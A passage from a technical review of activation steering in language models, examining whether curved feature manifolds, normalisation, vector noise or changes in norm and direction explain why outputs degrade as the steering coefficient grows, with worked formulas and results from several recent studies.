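Neither of the geometric measures tests for curvature. A circle and a straight line both have an intrinsic dimension of 1, and manifold capacity depends on how the two clouds are positioned relative to each other. So although the study is good evidence that separation predicts steerability, it doesn't show whether curvature would improve the prediction. The results are also correlations from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers didn't check whether longer answers stayed fluent for the behaviours that were easy to steer.

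A synthetic experiment in the same study shows that a straight feature can be hard to recover. Bhattarai and Alhanai generated activations containing one target direction and up to 120 interfering features, took the difference of means from 400 pairs and compared it with the true direction. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the two directions matched. The target feature was straight in every run, so the poor matches came entirely from noise and interference. These could plausibly explain unreliable steering in real models when there are few examples, but they explain Phi's weak results on two-choice questions less well, because Raval's team used many examples.

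### What a direct measurement would need

Researchers have so far only inferred that abstract traits are curved, mainly because a nonlinear method scores better on some of them. None of these studies compares the length of a path along a trait's surface with the straight-line distance between the same activations, or checks whether activations for successive levels of a trait follow a curve. The traits may still be curved, even if they are also noisy.

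The data from *Curveball Steering* would be a reasonable starting point. For each tone, the team kept neutral answers with a trait score of 5 to 20 and strong answers with a score of 90 to 100. This gives only two centroids, which isn't enough to tell whether the activations between them follow a line or a curve. Adding answers at intermediate levels would give more centroids. If the middle ones lay a distance d from the line of length s joining the two end centroids, the curvature would be about 8d/s², using the approximation for a short arc.

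The levels would not need to be evenly spaced, because uneven steps along a straight line still fall on that line. But the answers at each level would need to address the same prompts and be similar in length, or differences in content could move the centroids off the line. Researchers could then fit the curve to half of the answers and check it against the other half. A bend that appeared in both halves and was larger than the uncertainty in the centroids would be much better evidence of curvature than a higher steering score.

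## What happens to outputs as the steering coefficient grows

A model steered too strongly repeats itself or writes nonsense. This would happen at a large enough steering coefficient α even if all the model's features were straight, so the breakdown alone doesn't show that activations have left a curved manifold, which is how papers often explain it. Testing many values of α shows where the decline begins, but it may not identify the cause, because several causes can produce almost the same pattern of decline.

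### How a sweep works

In a sweep, researchers fix the model, layer, steering vector and prompts, then repeat the same test at a series of coefficients, often including negative ones. They usually score both the target behaviour and the damage to the rest of the output.

Researchers measure the target behaviour by recording the probability of the matching answer to a multiple-choice question, or by asking another language model to judge longer answers. The judge's scores depend heavily on its instructions. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) told their judge to accept any text with a word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so a model that only repeated "happiness" would get the top score for joy.

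Damage is harder to score. A judge can rate coherence directly. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives each token of the text. Nonsense usually has a high perplexity, but one word repeated a hundred times can have a low one because the repetition is easy to predict. Cross-entropy is the same average without the exponential, and researchers often compute it on existing web text. It then also rises if steering shifts probability toward text more cheerful than the web text, even if everything the model writes is fluent. Accuracy on arithmetic or exam questions is more reliable, but it doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from broken text or bad reasoning.

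Coefficients from different studies are not comparable because steering vectors differ in length. A better measure is the length of the push relative to the activation's norm:

ρ = ‖αv‖ / ‖x‖

Early sweeps showed the usual pattern, in which steering has little effect at first, then works, then gets worse as the coefficient α grows. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, von Rütte and colleagues (2024) found that the presence of a concept followed an S-shaped curve as α grew, while cross-entropy rose roughly with α². Stickland and colleagues (2024) found that strong steering could reduce performance about as much as halving pre-training compute.

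### Why small coefficients often do little

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) pushed GPT-2's activations away from their natural positions and found that small pushes barely changed the output, while larger ones changed it sharply. They called the regions where the output barely changes "activation plateaus". A push towards another natural activation took effect at a shorter distance than a push in a random direction.

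The difference between the steered and unsteered output distributions should change little at small α even without a plateau. It is zero at α = 0 and cannot be negative, so in a smooth model it usually grows in proportion to α² at first. A plateau has to be flatter than this quadratic curve.

A behaviour can also seem to switch on suddenly even though the activation changes steadily. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow et al., 2025) treats steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept, and examples in the prompt as evidence for that concept. The two effects add in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Suppose a behaviour starts at log-odds of −4 and each unit of α adds 2. At α = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, its probability is about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. If the prompt's examples add another 2,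 the behaviour reaches 50% at α = 1 instead of α = 2.

Plotting log-odds instead of probability helps separate these explanations, since a plateau would keep the log-odds flat too.

### A working range without curvature

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive much of the usual change in outputs from a simplified model without curvature. Each context has its own activation, and a single matrix multiplication turns that activation into a score for every token, which determines the token probabilities. They define a concept as a group of tokens, and assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that the steering vector is a difference of means.

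Under these assumptions, the steered probability of a token z is proportional to

p(z) × e^(αM(z))

where p(z) is its probability without steering. M(z) measures, on a log scale, how much likelier the token is in the contexts that show the concept than in those that don't. The table works through an invented example in which "happy" has M = 1, "ecstatic" has M = 2 and every other token has M = 0.

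| α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 4.6% | 83.4% |
| 3.4 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 85.3% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.01% |

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the output. That average rises with α, so "happy" gains probability until about α = 3.4 and then loses it to "ecstatic". Most tokens in the simplified model follow the same pattern, and only those with the highest M keep gaining. The combined probability of the two joyful words rises along an S-shaped curve, but at α = 8 one word has almost all the probability. The useful range is at intermediate values of α, where the concept is common and several words still share the probability.

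The best coefficient depends on the prompt. If "ecstatic" started at 1% instead of 0.1%, "happy" would peak at about α = 2.3. Finding that different prompts need different coefficients is therefore not evidence of curvature.

For small α, the rise in cross-entropy on the training data is approximately

½ α² × (average variance of M)

There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, so a small step in either direction raises the loss. The approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as α grows. In the example, it gives a rise of 0.011 at α = 1, while the exact value is 0.017.

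To test these predictions, the team steered 11 models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, towards 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. They built each vector from 500 texts that showed the concept and 500 that didn't. At each coefficient, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts to measure the concept's presence, and computed cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

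Cross-entropy followed the predicted U shape around a coefficient of zero in every model. The probability of most tracked tokens rose and then fell. The presence of the concept followed an S-shaped curve in most cases, and the exceptions were partly due to the scoring. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil made the score rise early, dip and rise again, because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of the early rise. In other cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

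The simplified model only loosely describes steering in the middle layers. The tokens that dominated at large coefficients generally had the most extreme values of M with steering at the last layer, but not with steering at earlier layers.

### The limit at very large coefficients

In the simplified model, cross-entropy would keep rising without limit as α grew. In real models it levels off, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace this to normalisation. They prove that when the push applies at every token position, the final scores approach

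W · norm(v)

where W is the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores. For large negative coefficients, v becomes −v. Because every later block reads a normalised input, what it adds stays below a fixed size however large α becomes. The push eventually outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the final normalisation keeps only its direction.

The limit does not depend on the prompt, so every prompt leads to the same next-token probabilities. At α = 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" when steering toward joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" when steering toward mathematics. If steering continues during generation, the model draws each new token from nearly the same distribution, which is enough to produce repetition or a string of loosely related words.

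Other information fades well before this limit. If v is at right angles to the activation, the next normalisation multiplies the original activation by 1/√(1 + ρ²). This factor is 0.97 when the push is a quarter as long as the activation, 0.71 when they are equally long, 0.32 when the push is three times as long and 0.10 when it is ten times as long.

The proof holds for features of any shape, and even when v is a random vector. Repetitive text and a flat cross-entropy curve at very large coefficients are therefore not evidence of curvature. If curvature matters, its effects must appear at smaller coefficients, where the output still depends on the prompt.

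### A model that assumes off-manifold damage

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, attribute the decline to activations leaving a manifold. They steered Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from a benchmark called AxBench. For each question, they took one answer that showed the concept and one that showed its opposite, and calculated the model's probabilities for the two, p₊ and p₋. These give two scores:

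preference = log(p₊ / p₋)

utility = log((p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋))

If the two prepared answers have probabilities of 3% and 1%, for example, preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. Preference measures which answer is more likely, and utility is supposed to measure whether the model can still do the task. But utility counts every other output as a failure, so a fluent restaurant review that matches neither answer lowers the score as much as nonsense does.

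Near zero, preference rose roughly linearly with the steering coefficient, as Bigelow's account predicts, but the curve bent and flattened farther from zero. Utility was highest near zero, fell as the coefficient moved away in either direction, and eventually levelled off.

Changes to the model's weights gave similar curves. A weight change adds a vector that depends on the activation, so the decline does not require adding the same vector to every activation. But each activation moves in a straight line as the coefficient grows, so curvature could still explain the decline.

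To explain the curves, the team assume that natural activations concentrate in some region, and that later layers read an activation less reliably the farther it lies from that region. This is "off-manifold" in the sense of rare, since the region is not the curve of any particular feature. They represent the reliability by a validity-decay function:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the coefficient at which the steered activation meets the region, L sets how far it can go before reliability drops, and p sets how quickly reliability falls after that. Positive and negative coefficients have separate values of all three. The scores are then

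preference = (aα + b) × D(α) + c

utility = d × D(α) + e

where a to e are constants. For added vectors, the fits had an R² between 0.93 and 0.99 for preference and between 0.97 and 0.99 for utility. These are close fits, but the team chose the formula to express their assumption and did not compare it with measured distances from natural activations.

Normalisation alone gives a formula of the same form. Suppose that a later layer divides the steered activation by its length and reads the result along a direction w. The reading is

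(w·x + α w·v) / ‖x + αv‖

The numerator is a straight line in α, like aα + b. The squared length in the denominator is

‖x + αv‖² = ‖v‖² × ((α − α₀)² + L)

with α₀ = −x·v/‖v‖² and L = ‖x‖²/‖v‖² − α₀². Dividing by the length is therefore the same, apart from a constant, as multiplying by D(α) with p = ½. If v has no component along w, the reading is a constant times D(α), which is the utility formula. In this derivation, α₀ is simply the coefficient at which the steered activation is shortest, and no manifold is involved.

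Gemma and Qwen have many nonlinear layers after the point where the steering vector is added, so this calculation doesn't show that normalisation caused their decline. But it does mean that a high R² can't be used to tell normalisation from off-manifold damage. The fitted value of p could help, because with p = ½ preference levels off away from its baseline, while with a larger p it eventually returns to c. A more direct test would use several steering vectors of equal length, measure how far each one moves activations from natural ones, and check whether utility falls most for the vectors that move them farthest.

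### Sweeps with a late decline or none

Some sweeps show no decline because they stop before the coefficient is large enough to cause one. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered answers to questions about climate change towards one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to the future. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value, so if the steered answer is chosen 50% of the time, steering had no average effect on that value.

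The sweep in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 20 questions for each value. The push lengths below are scaled from the target ratio of about 15% at α = 26. The corrected vectors are designed to leave the other three values unchanged.

| α | Approximate ρ | Target value, standard vectors | Target value, corrected vectors | Other values, standard vectors | Other values, corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
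| 15 | 0.09 | 62.5% | 71.2% | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 65.6% | 74.4% | 64.6% | 61.0% |
| 26 | 0.15 | 68.1% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| 35 | 0.20 | 71.9% | 80.0% | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| 45 | 0.26 | 74.4% | 80.0% | 62.7% | 47.3% |

Emphasis on the target value showed no real decline up to α = 45. At that coefficient, the scaled steering vector was only about a quarter as long as the activation, so normalisation weakens the rest of the activation by about 3%. The judge scored emphasis rather than coherence, so the sweep could have missed a decline in fluency.

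In a second sweep, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for the target value peaked early, rising from 45.0% at α = 15 to 57.5% at 20, then falling to 45.0% at 25 and 42.5% at 30. These vectors were corrected too, but each started from a single pair of prompts instead of an average over many. Each score comes from only 40 comparisons, and Pan and colleagues caution that a 10-point swing between neighbouring coefficients is within the noise. If the decline is real, it probably didn't happen because normalisation removed other information, since the longest push had a ρ of only about 0.23.

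Accuracy can decline after much smaller steps. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method that steers each generated token separately. It calculates the direction that most increases the model's confidence in the token it currently favours, then moves a distance α along it. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 50.9% without steering to 54.1% at α = 0.2, and accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 34.2% to 36.2% at α = 0.3. Both had begun to fall by α = 0.5.

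This rise and fall occurred without a fixed vector. The team suggest that larger steps distort the geometry of the activations, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that the method can reinforce a confident error, since it strengthens whatever token the model already favours. Gains were largest on the 5% of questions where the model was least confident, at 14.4 percentage points compared with 2.6 overall. The best coefficient for the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.3 across four reasoning tasks.

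### Five explanations for the same decline

At least five causes could make outputs worse as α grows, and more than one may act at once. They differ in what determines the α at which outputs start to degrade and in what would prevent the damage.

| Cause | What determines when damage begins | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is curved | The starting value and the direction of the push | Moving the same distance along the curve |
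| The push goes past the natural range of a straight feature | How much of the range is left beyond the starting value | Stopping at the largest natural value |
| The push drowns out other features | The relative length ρ, almost regardless of what v represents | A shorter push |
| The vector contains unrelated content | The amount of that content, multiplied by α | A cleaner vector of the same length |
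| Errors build up over generated tokens | The length of the answer | Shorter answers, or steering fewer tokens |

When a feature lies along a straight line, activations that start higher leave the natural range at a smaller positive steering coefficient. Starting points on a circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week, have no such order. The Monday-to-Tuesday vector moves Monday forwards and Friday backwards, although both are equally natural starting points.

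If a feature's manifold is curved, steering should also fail halfway to a target and recover at the target itself. On a straight feature, such as an ideal scale of ages, the point halfway between 20 and 40 is 30, so α = 0.5 should be at least as safe as α = 1. On a curve, the halfway point can be the worst on the path, as it was on some of the straight paths that Wurgaft's team tested. This pattern helps identify curvature only when the feature has natural values in between, because a straight line between two separate clusters also crosses an empty region.

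Steering can push an activation too far even when the feature is a straight line. Suppose natural activations range from −2 to 2 along a direction. An activation at 0 can move 2 units before it leaves this range, but one at 1.5 can move only half a unit. Damage should therefore begin at a similar final position rather than at a similar coefficient. Later layers may respond unpredictably to activations outside this range because training rarely produced them. Such activations would be off the manifold in the sense that they are rare, but they would still lie exactly on the feature's line.

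If steering did damage only by drowning out other features, a random vector should do about as much damage as a steering vector of the same length, and answers to different prompts should become more alike as ρ grows. Heimersheim and Mendel found that a random push had to be longer to affect the output, which suggests that length is not all that matters for moderate pushes. At very large coefficients, the limit proved by Taimeskhanov and colleagues implies that drowning out other features is unavoidable.

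A steering vector can contain content unrelated to its target. The four standard vectors that Pan and colleagues used in the 3B model had cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.87, so each pushed partly in the direction of the others. The team interpret the shared part as a general tendency to be opinionated. To correct for it, they combine the vectors so that the total push has no component along the three other values. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the combination is 2.78 times the target vector minus 2.22 times the other, which has a component of 1 along the target vector and 0 along the other.

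At α = 45, this correction lowered emphasis on the other values from 62.7% to 47.3% and raised emphasis on the target from 74.4% to 80.0%. A better fixed vector was enough to produce this improvement, as it was for the vectors that Azizi's team cleaned.

Xu and colleagues also found that the choice of vector matters a great deal. On the psychopathy questions, where the unsteered models scored 50%, difference-of-means vectors reached only 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. Vectors trained to change which prepared answer the model preferred, while keeping both answers probable, reached 99% and 98%. Since a fixed vector could do the task almost perfectly, the poor difference-of-means results were not due to a limit of additive steering itself. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unrelated content in the vector, though, because training could also have strengthened the useful part.

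Errors can build up over a long answer. Suppose that at each token a steered model has a 1% chance of making a mistake from which the text doesn't recover. Then 99% of one-token answers would avoid such a mistake, but only 37% of 100-token answers and 5% of 300-token answers would. If the chance were 0.1%, 74% of 300-token answers would avoid one. A modest increase in α could therefore ruin long answers while barely changing the score on a multiple-choice test.

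Accumulated errors can't be the only cause of the measured declines. The cross-entropy test used existing web text and the utility score used prepared answers, so the steered model was predicting tokens it had not written, and its errors could not accumulate. Both scores still worsened. But neither score directly measures incoherence, so accumulated errors may still explain much of the nonsense in long answers.

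### Which sweeps could separate the causes

Pan's sweep comes closest to testing for unrelated content, because it compares two versions of each vector at the same coefficients. The tests on fixed text show that a decline can occur without accumulated errors. None of the four recent studies grouped its results by where each activation started along a feature, so none tests the predictions specific to curvature. Most of their targets were abstract traits, such as joy or power-seeking, with no known curve to compare with.

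A sweep on numbers or ages could better test whether curvature causes the damage. Researchers could build a steering vector from age 20 to age 40, add it to activations for many ages, and record the predicted age and the fluency of a longer continuation. A random vector of the same length would show how much damage comes from drowning out other features, and a vector built from more examples would show how much comes from noise in the vector. They could also compare α = 0.5 with α = 1, and the straight step with a move along the fitted curve. If the damage peaked at α = 0.5 and disappeared on the curved path, while the random vector did little damage, curvature would be the best explanation.

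Averaging over prompts hides much of this. If ten prompts each switch abruptly at a different coefficient from 1 to 10, the average rises gradually, though no single prompt does. If the output fails halfway for some starting values and later for others, the average may decline smoothly. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Pan and colleagues estimated the effect of small pushes on each question and found that its standard deviation across questions was almost 12 times its mean. They also found that the differences were partly systematic, with larger effects on questions about complex policy choices than on purely factual ones.

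An averaged sweep can still show how much of a behaviour a given vector produces and how much it degrades the output on the chosen prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest discarding coefficients at which a few tokens dominate the output or the prompt no longer affects it, then choosing the one that produces the strongest behaviour while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit. This procedure works whatever caused the decline, so the averaged curve can't be used to identify the cause.

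## Is the damage done by the norm or by the direction?

Adding a steering vector changes both the norm and the direction of an activation, and either change could degrade the output. Several recent methods are based on the assumption that the change in norm is the problem, so they rotate the activation to keep its norm fixed. The most careful comparison so far suggests that most of the damage comes from the change in direction, and that keeping the norm fixed can make the damage worse under strong steering. But the comparison doesn't show how much curvature matters, because an activation can leave a feature's curved manifold while its norm stays the same.

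### Rotation instead of addition

Let the steering vector v have length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between an activation x and v. This "concept score" is 1 when x points along v and 0 when the two are at right angles. Plain addition changes the norm by the factor

‖x + αv‖ / ‖x‖ = √(1 + 2ac + a²), with a = α/‖x‖

The factor depends on c and on the length of x, so the same coefficient stretches some tokens' activations more than others and may shorten a few.

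You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, avoid this by turning the activation along the shortest arc towards v. If θ is the angle between x and v, and x̂ is x scaled to length 1, the new direction is

[sin((1 − t)θ) x̂ + sin(tθ) v] / sin θ

where t is the share of the angle to cover. They then multiply by the old norm. A gate chooses t separately for each token and sets it to zero when the activation already leans far enough towards v.

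*Angular Steering* rotates the part of each activation that lies in a fixed plane and leaves the rest unchanged. The plane contains the feature's direction and the main direction along which estimates of that direction vary from layer to layer. The method can rotate every activation by the same angle or to the same final angle, and the experiments rotate to the same final angle.

The argument for both methods is that normalisation makes a layer's input independent of the activation's norm, so the direction should carry the information. You et al. also report that in Llama 3.1 8B, activations for truthful and untruthful answers had average norms within 1% of each other at every layer.

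This is good evidence that the norm doesn't encode truthfulness, but the norm could still affect how well the model works, because it changes the relative size of what later layers add. *Angular Steering* largely avoids this issue by rotating each layer's input after normalisation instead of editing the residual stream.

### Text can break at a constant norm

If a changed norm were the main cause of broken text, rotation should prevent most of it, because rotation keeps the norm fixed. In the published tests, rotation did better than addition at moderate strengths but still failed at high ones.

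You et al. scored free-form answers by multiplying the truthful share by the informative share. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.4 without steering, 68.0 with a fixed vector and 77.8 with rotation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.2, 49.7 and 54.6, respectively. The rotation also had the gate, which the fixed vector lacked, so these results don't isolate the effect of keeping the norm.

Their sweep in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B is more useful here because the norm stays constant. As the maximum rotation increased from 0.5 to 1, the combined score fell from 54.3 to 11.4. The share of informative answers dropped from 92% to 12%, while the share of truthful answers rose from 59% to 97%. The model apparently became evasive, which is not the same as becoming incoherent, but a change of norm can't explain the decline.

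In *Angular Steering*, keeping the norm fixed was not enough to keep the text coherent in every model. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle, but two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the perplexity of the answers was well above normal for more than half of the circle. *Angular Steering* attributes this to several features sharing the plane. Rotating only the activations that already pointed partly along the feature's direction kept perplexity closer to normal.

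An independent comparison also finds no clear advantage for rotation. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For the same amount of steering, methods that build their intervention without training, including the difference of means and Spherical Steering, generally had worse side effects than methods that learn it. One comparison on the smaller model included only methods that improved a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by at least 0.1, a threshold that the difference of means met and Spherical Steering missed.

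### Six steering rules at matched angles

To separate the effects of norm and direction, researchers have to change each while holding the other fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva did this in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered every token position at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. They took the concepts from four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each dataset, they computed a difference of means from 256 pairs of examples and scaled it to length 1.

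Any activation can be written as

x = ‖x‖ (c v + √(1 − c²) u)

where u is the direction of whatever part of x is at right angles to v. Steering towards v changes the balance between the two parts, and the rules differ in how they set that balance and the final length. Here γ is the concept score the researchers want to reach, θ is the starting angle between x and v, and Δ is a fixed turn.

| Rule | Steered activation | Keeps the norm | Same concept score for every token |
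|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | x + αv | No | No |
| Addition with the norm restored | ‖x‖ (x + αv) / ‖x + αv‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | x + αv, with α set for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target | ‖x‖ (γv + √(1 − γ²) u) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | ‖x‖ (cos(θ − Δ) v + sin(θ − Δ) u) | Yes | No |
| Rotation with a norm factor | β‖x‖ (γv + √(1 − γ²) u) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

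For matched addition, the coefficient is

α = ‖x‖ (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Matched addition gives exactly the same direction as rotation to a target, so any difference between the two rules comes from the norm. Matched addition leaves the u part at its original length, so the norm grows by a factor of √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²). For an activation that starts at right angles to v, the factor is 1.05 at γ = 0.3, 1.15 at γ = 0.5 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. Rotation to a target keeps the total length and shrinks the u part instead, to 71% of its original length for the same activation at γ = 0.7.

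### What the direction and the norm each do

Aparin and Gaintseva first checked where the concepts are stored by training linear probes on the raw activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. For one of the sentiment datasets, probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama were right 91.2% of the time with raw activations, 91.0% with scaled activations and 52.4% with the norm alone. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling to length 1 never changed the accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and probes on the norm alone were right between 45% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The proponents of rotation are therefore right that the direction carries these concepts.

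They then measured damage by perplexity on 200 passages of Wikipedia text, as a multiple of the unsteered model's perplexity. With γ fixed, they varied only β:

| Target γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Test folds in which β = 1.2 was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 10 of 70 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 40 of 70 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 62 of 70 |
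| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 70 of 70 |

At γ = 0.7, a norm 20% above the original (β = 1.2) reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and was the best setting in every fold. Shortening the activation made perplexity much worse. The norm had little effect on steering. The average improvement on the concept tasks was 3.5 percentage points at β = 1 and 4.8 at β = 1.2, and β mattered even less at smaller angles. So a larger norm does not by itself break the model's predictions. Since 1.2 was the largest factor tested, the best one may be higher.

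The direction matters far more, however. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.7 at a constant norm multiplied perplexity by 19, and the best norm factor undid slightly less than half of that increase. At 83.5 times its normal perplexity, a model can barely predict ordinary text. Few people would choose γ = 0.7, because the concept tasks improved more at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.3 and below, changing β altered perplexity by 4% at most.

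These are averages over very different models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a ratio of 453 at γ = 0.7 and β = 1, and 282 at β = 1.2. The measure also uses existing text, so it doesn't show what the models would have written. But accuracy on general-knowledge questions followed the same pattern, and matched addition usually retained more of it than rotation to a target did.

The results don't directly test You and colleagues' method, whose gate leaves many tokens unchanged. Rotating to a target gives every token the same concept score. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) warns that this forces large rotations on tokens that have little to do with the concept. With a target of 0.7, an activation at right angles to v must turn 44°, while one that already scores 0.5 must turn only 14°. The paper proposes a smaller steering budget for tokens with little initial alignment.

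How the rotation is spread over tokens also matters when the norm is fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva compared restored-norm addition with rotation by a fixed angle, after adjusting both to the same average concept score. At high scores, fixed-angle rotation had much higher perplexity. One cause may be the first token of the prompt, which has an unusually large norm in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a vector barely turns an activation much longer than the vector, while fixed-angle rotation turns it as much as any other. This can't fully explain the damage, because matched addition also turns the first token all the way to the target and still does fairly well.

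Restoring the norm after plain addition made little difference to perplexity or task performance, so the correction is probably of little use for ordinary additive steering.

### Why a longer activation might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm partly determines how much information an activation can hold. If strong steering has to fit the concept into the original norm, less room remains for the other information the model needs to write fluently. They present this as a hypothesis and do not test it.

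The arithmetic of the residual stream narrows down how it could work. Changing β scales the concept and everything else by the same factor, so the next layer receives exactly the same input. The only difference comes when the layer adds its output f to the activation y:

βy + f = β(y + f/β)

Later layers normalise their input, which removes the factor β. Multiplying the activation by β is therefore equivalent to dividing the output of every later layer by β. With β = 1.2, each later layer contributes about 17% less.

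This suggests a simpler explanation, in which later layers compute poor outputs from a badly rotated activation and a longer activation dilutes them. It would also fit the finding that β hardly matters at small angles, where those outputs should still be sound. Researchers could test it by steering strongly at a fixed norm while replacing the later layers' outputs with those from an unsteered run. If perplexity recovered, the later outputs would be the likely source of the damage. A lack of room in the steered activation would be a harder way to explain the recovery, because replacing the outputs would not change how much room there was.

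Another of their experiments held the norm and the concept score constant and turned only u, the rest of the activation. A turn of 0.2 radians, about 11°, raised perplexity by 22% to 23% on average. The increase was 32% to 43% when u was turned towards the directions along which activations vary most, and 15% to 21% when it was turned towards random directions. These figures come from only a few combinations of model and dataset, but they suggest that the damage depends on how the rotation changes the rest of the activation as well as on how far it moves the activation towards the concept.

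### The constant-norm sphere and the weekday circle

All activations with the same norm lie on a sphere centred on zero. Some researchers treat this sphere as the surface that steered activations should stay on. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), for example, models activations as points on a sphere because norms at a given layer tend to be similar, and restores the original norm after each edit. The assumption that norms are similar is weaker for some models than for others. In Gemma 2 9B, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of the norm ranged from 17% of the mean on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

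Even if every activation had the same norm, the sphere containing them would be a different surface from the feature manifold. In GPT-2-XL, the sphere has 1,599 dimensions and the weekday circle has one. Keeping the norm fixed rules out only one direction of movement.

In the earlier Wednesday example, the activation has a norm of 10r and the circle a radius of r. Restoring the norm after adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector means multiplying everything by 0.988:

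| | Inside the weekday plane | Outside it | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 1.00r | 9.95r | 10.00r |
| After adding the vector | 1.86r | 9.95r | 10.12r |
| After restoring the norm | 1.83r | 9.83r | 10.00r |

The activation is back on the sphere but still far outside the circle. The correction has also slightly weakened the part of the activation unrelated to the weekday. Shrinking the whole activation until the in-plane radius was r again would reduce its norm to 5.45r and nearly halve the unrelated part.

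Rotating towards v doesn't help, because adding v and then restoring the norm gives the same point as rotating to the same concept score. The Wednesday example corresponds to a concept score of only 0.18. At γ = 0.7, the part along v alone would be 7r long, so the activation would lie at seven times the circle's radius even though its norm hadn't changed.

Rotating from one weekday's centroid to another's also leaves the curve. The weekday circle lies on the sphere like a line of latitude near a pole, and the shortest path between two points on the same latitude generally leaves that latitude. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, this path has an in-plane radius of 0.22r, the same to two decimal places as the straight line through activation space.

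Rotation could follow the circle if it used the right plane and centre. Rotating by 51.4° in the weekday plane would move every day to the next one, which adding a fixed vector cannot do. The fixed-offset version of *Angular Steering* also rotates activations by a constant angle, but its published method chooses the plane differently. The paper's experiments also rotate every activation to the same final angle, which would map every weekday to the same day.

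Norm-preserving methods could also move activations off the manifold because they rotate around zero, which may not be the manifold's centre. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the weekday centroids form a nearly circular loop in the top two principal components, but researchers normally measure principal components from the average of the data, not from zero. If the loop's centre is offset from zero within that plane, the weekdays have different norms, and no sphere centred on zero passes through them all.

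Leaving the circle may not always be harmful. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B affected the activation at layer 28. The effect was weakest around the seven days of the week, and these low-sensitivity regions extended outwards beyond the circle like spokes, with more sensitive regions between them. Natural activations also left the circle. When a prompt pointed equally to two days, the in-plane radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when it pointed to one, but the activation usually stayed close to one of those two days' spokes.

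The steered Wednesday is about 6° from the Wednesday spoke, so if the spokes extend that far, the model may process it much like any other Wednesday. Adding the same vector to a Tuesday puts it almost midway between the Tuesday and Wednesday spokes, where a small further change could have a larger effect. In both cases the norm is within about 1% of its usual value, so checking or restoring it wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

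## When a straight step is close enough to a move along the curve

Later layers receive only the endpoint of an edit, so the harm from a straight step depends on how far it ends from the point that a move along the curve would have reached. Several common uses of steering keep that distance small enough to ignore. For the others, some methods correct the step, although much of their measured gain seems to have other causes.

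### Two tests for a small miss

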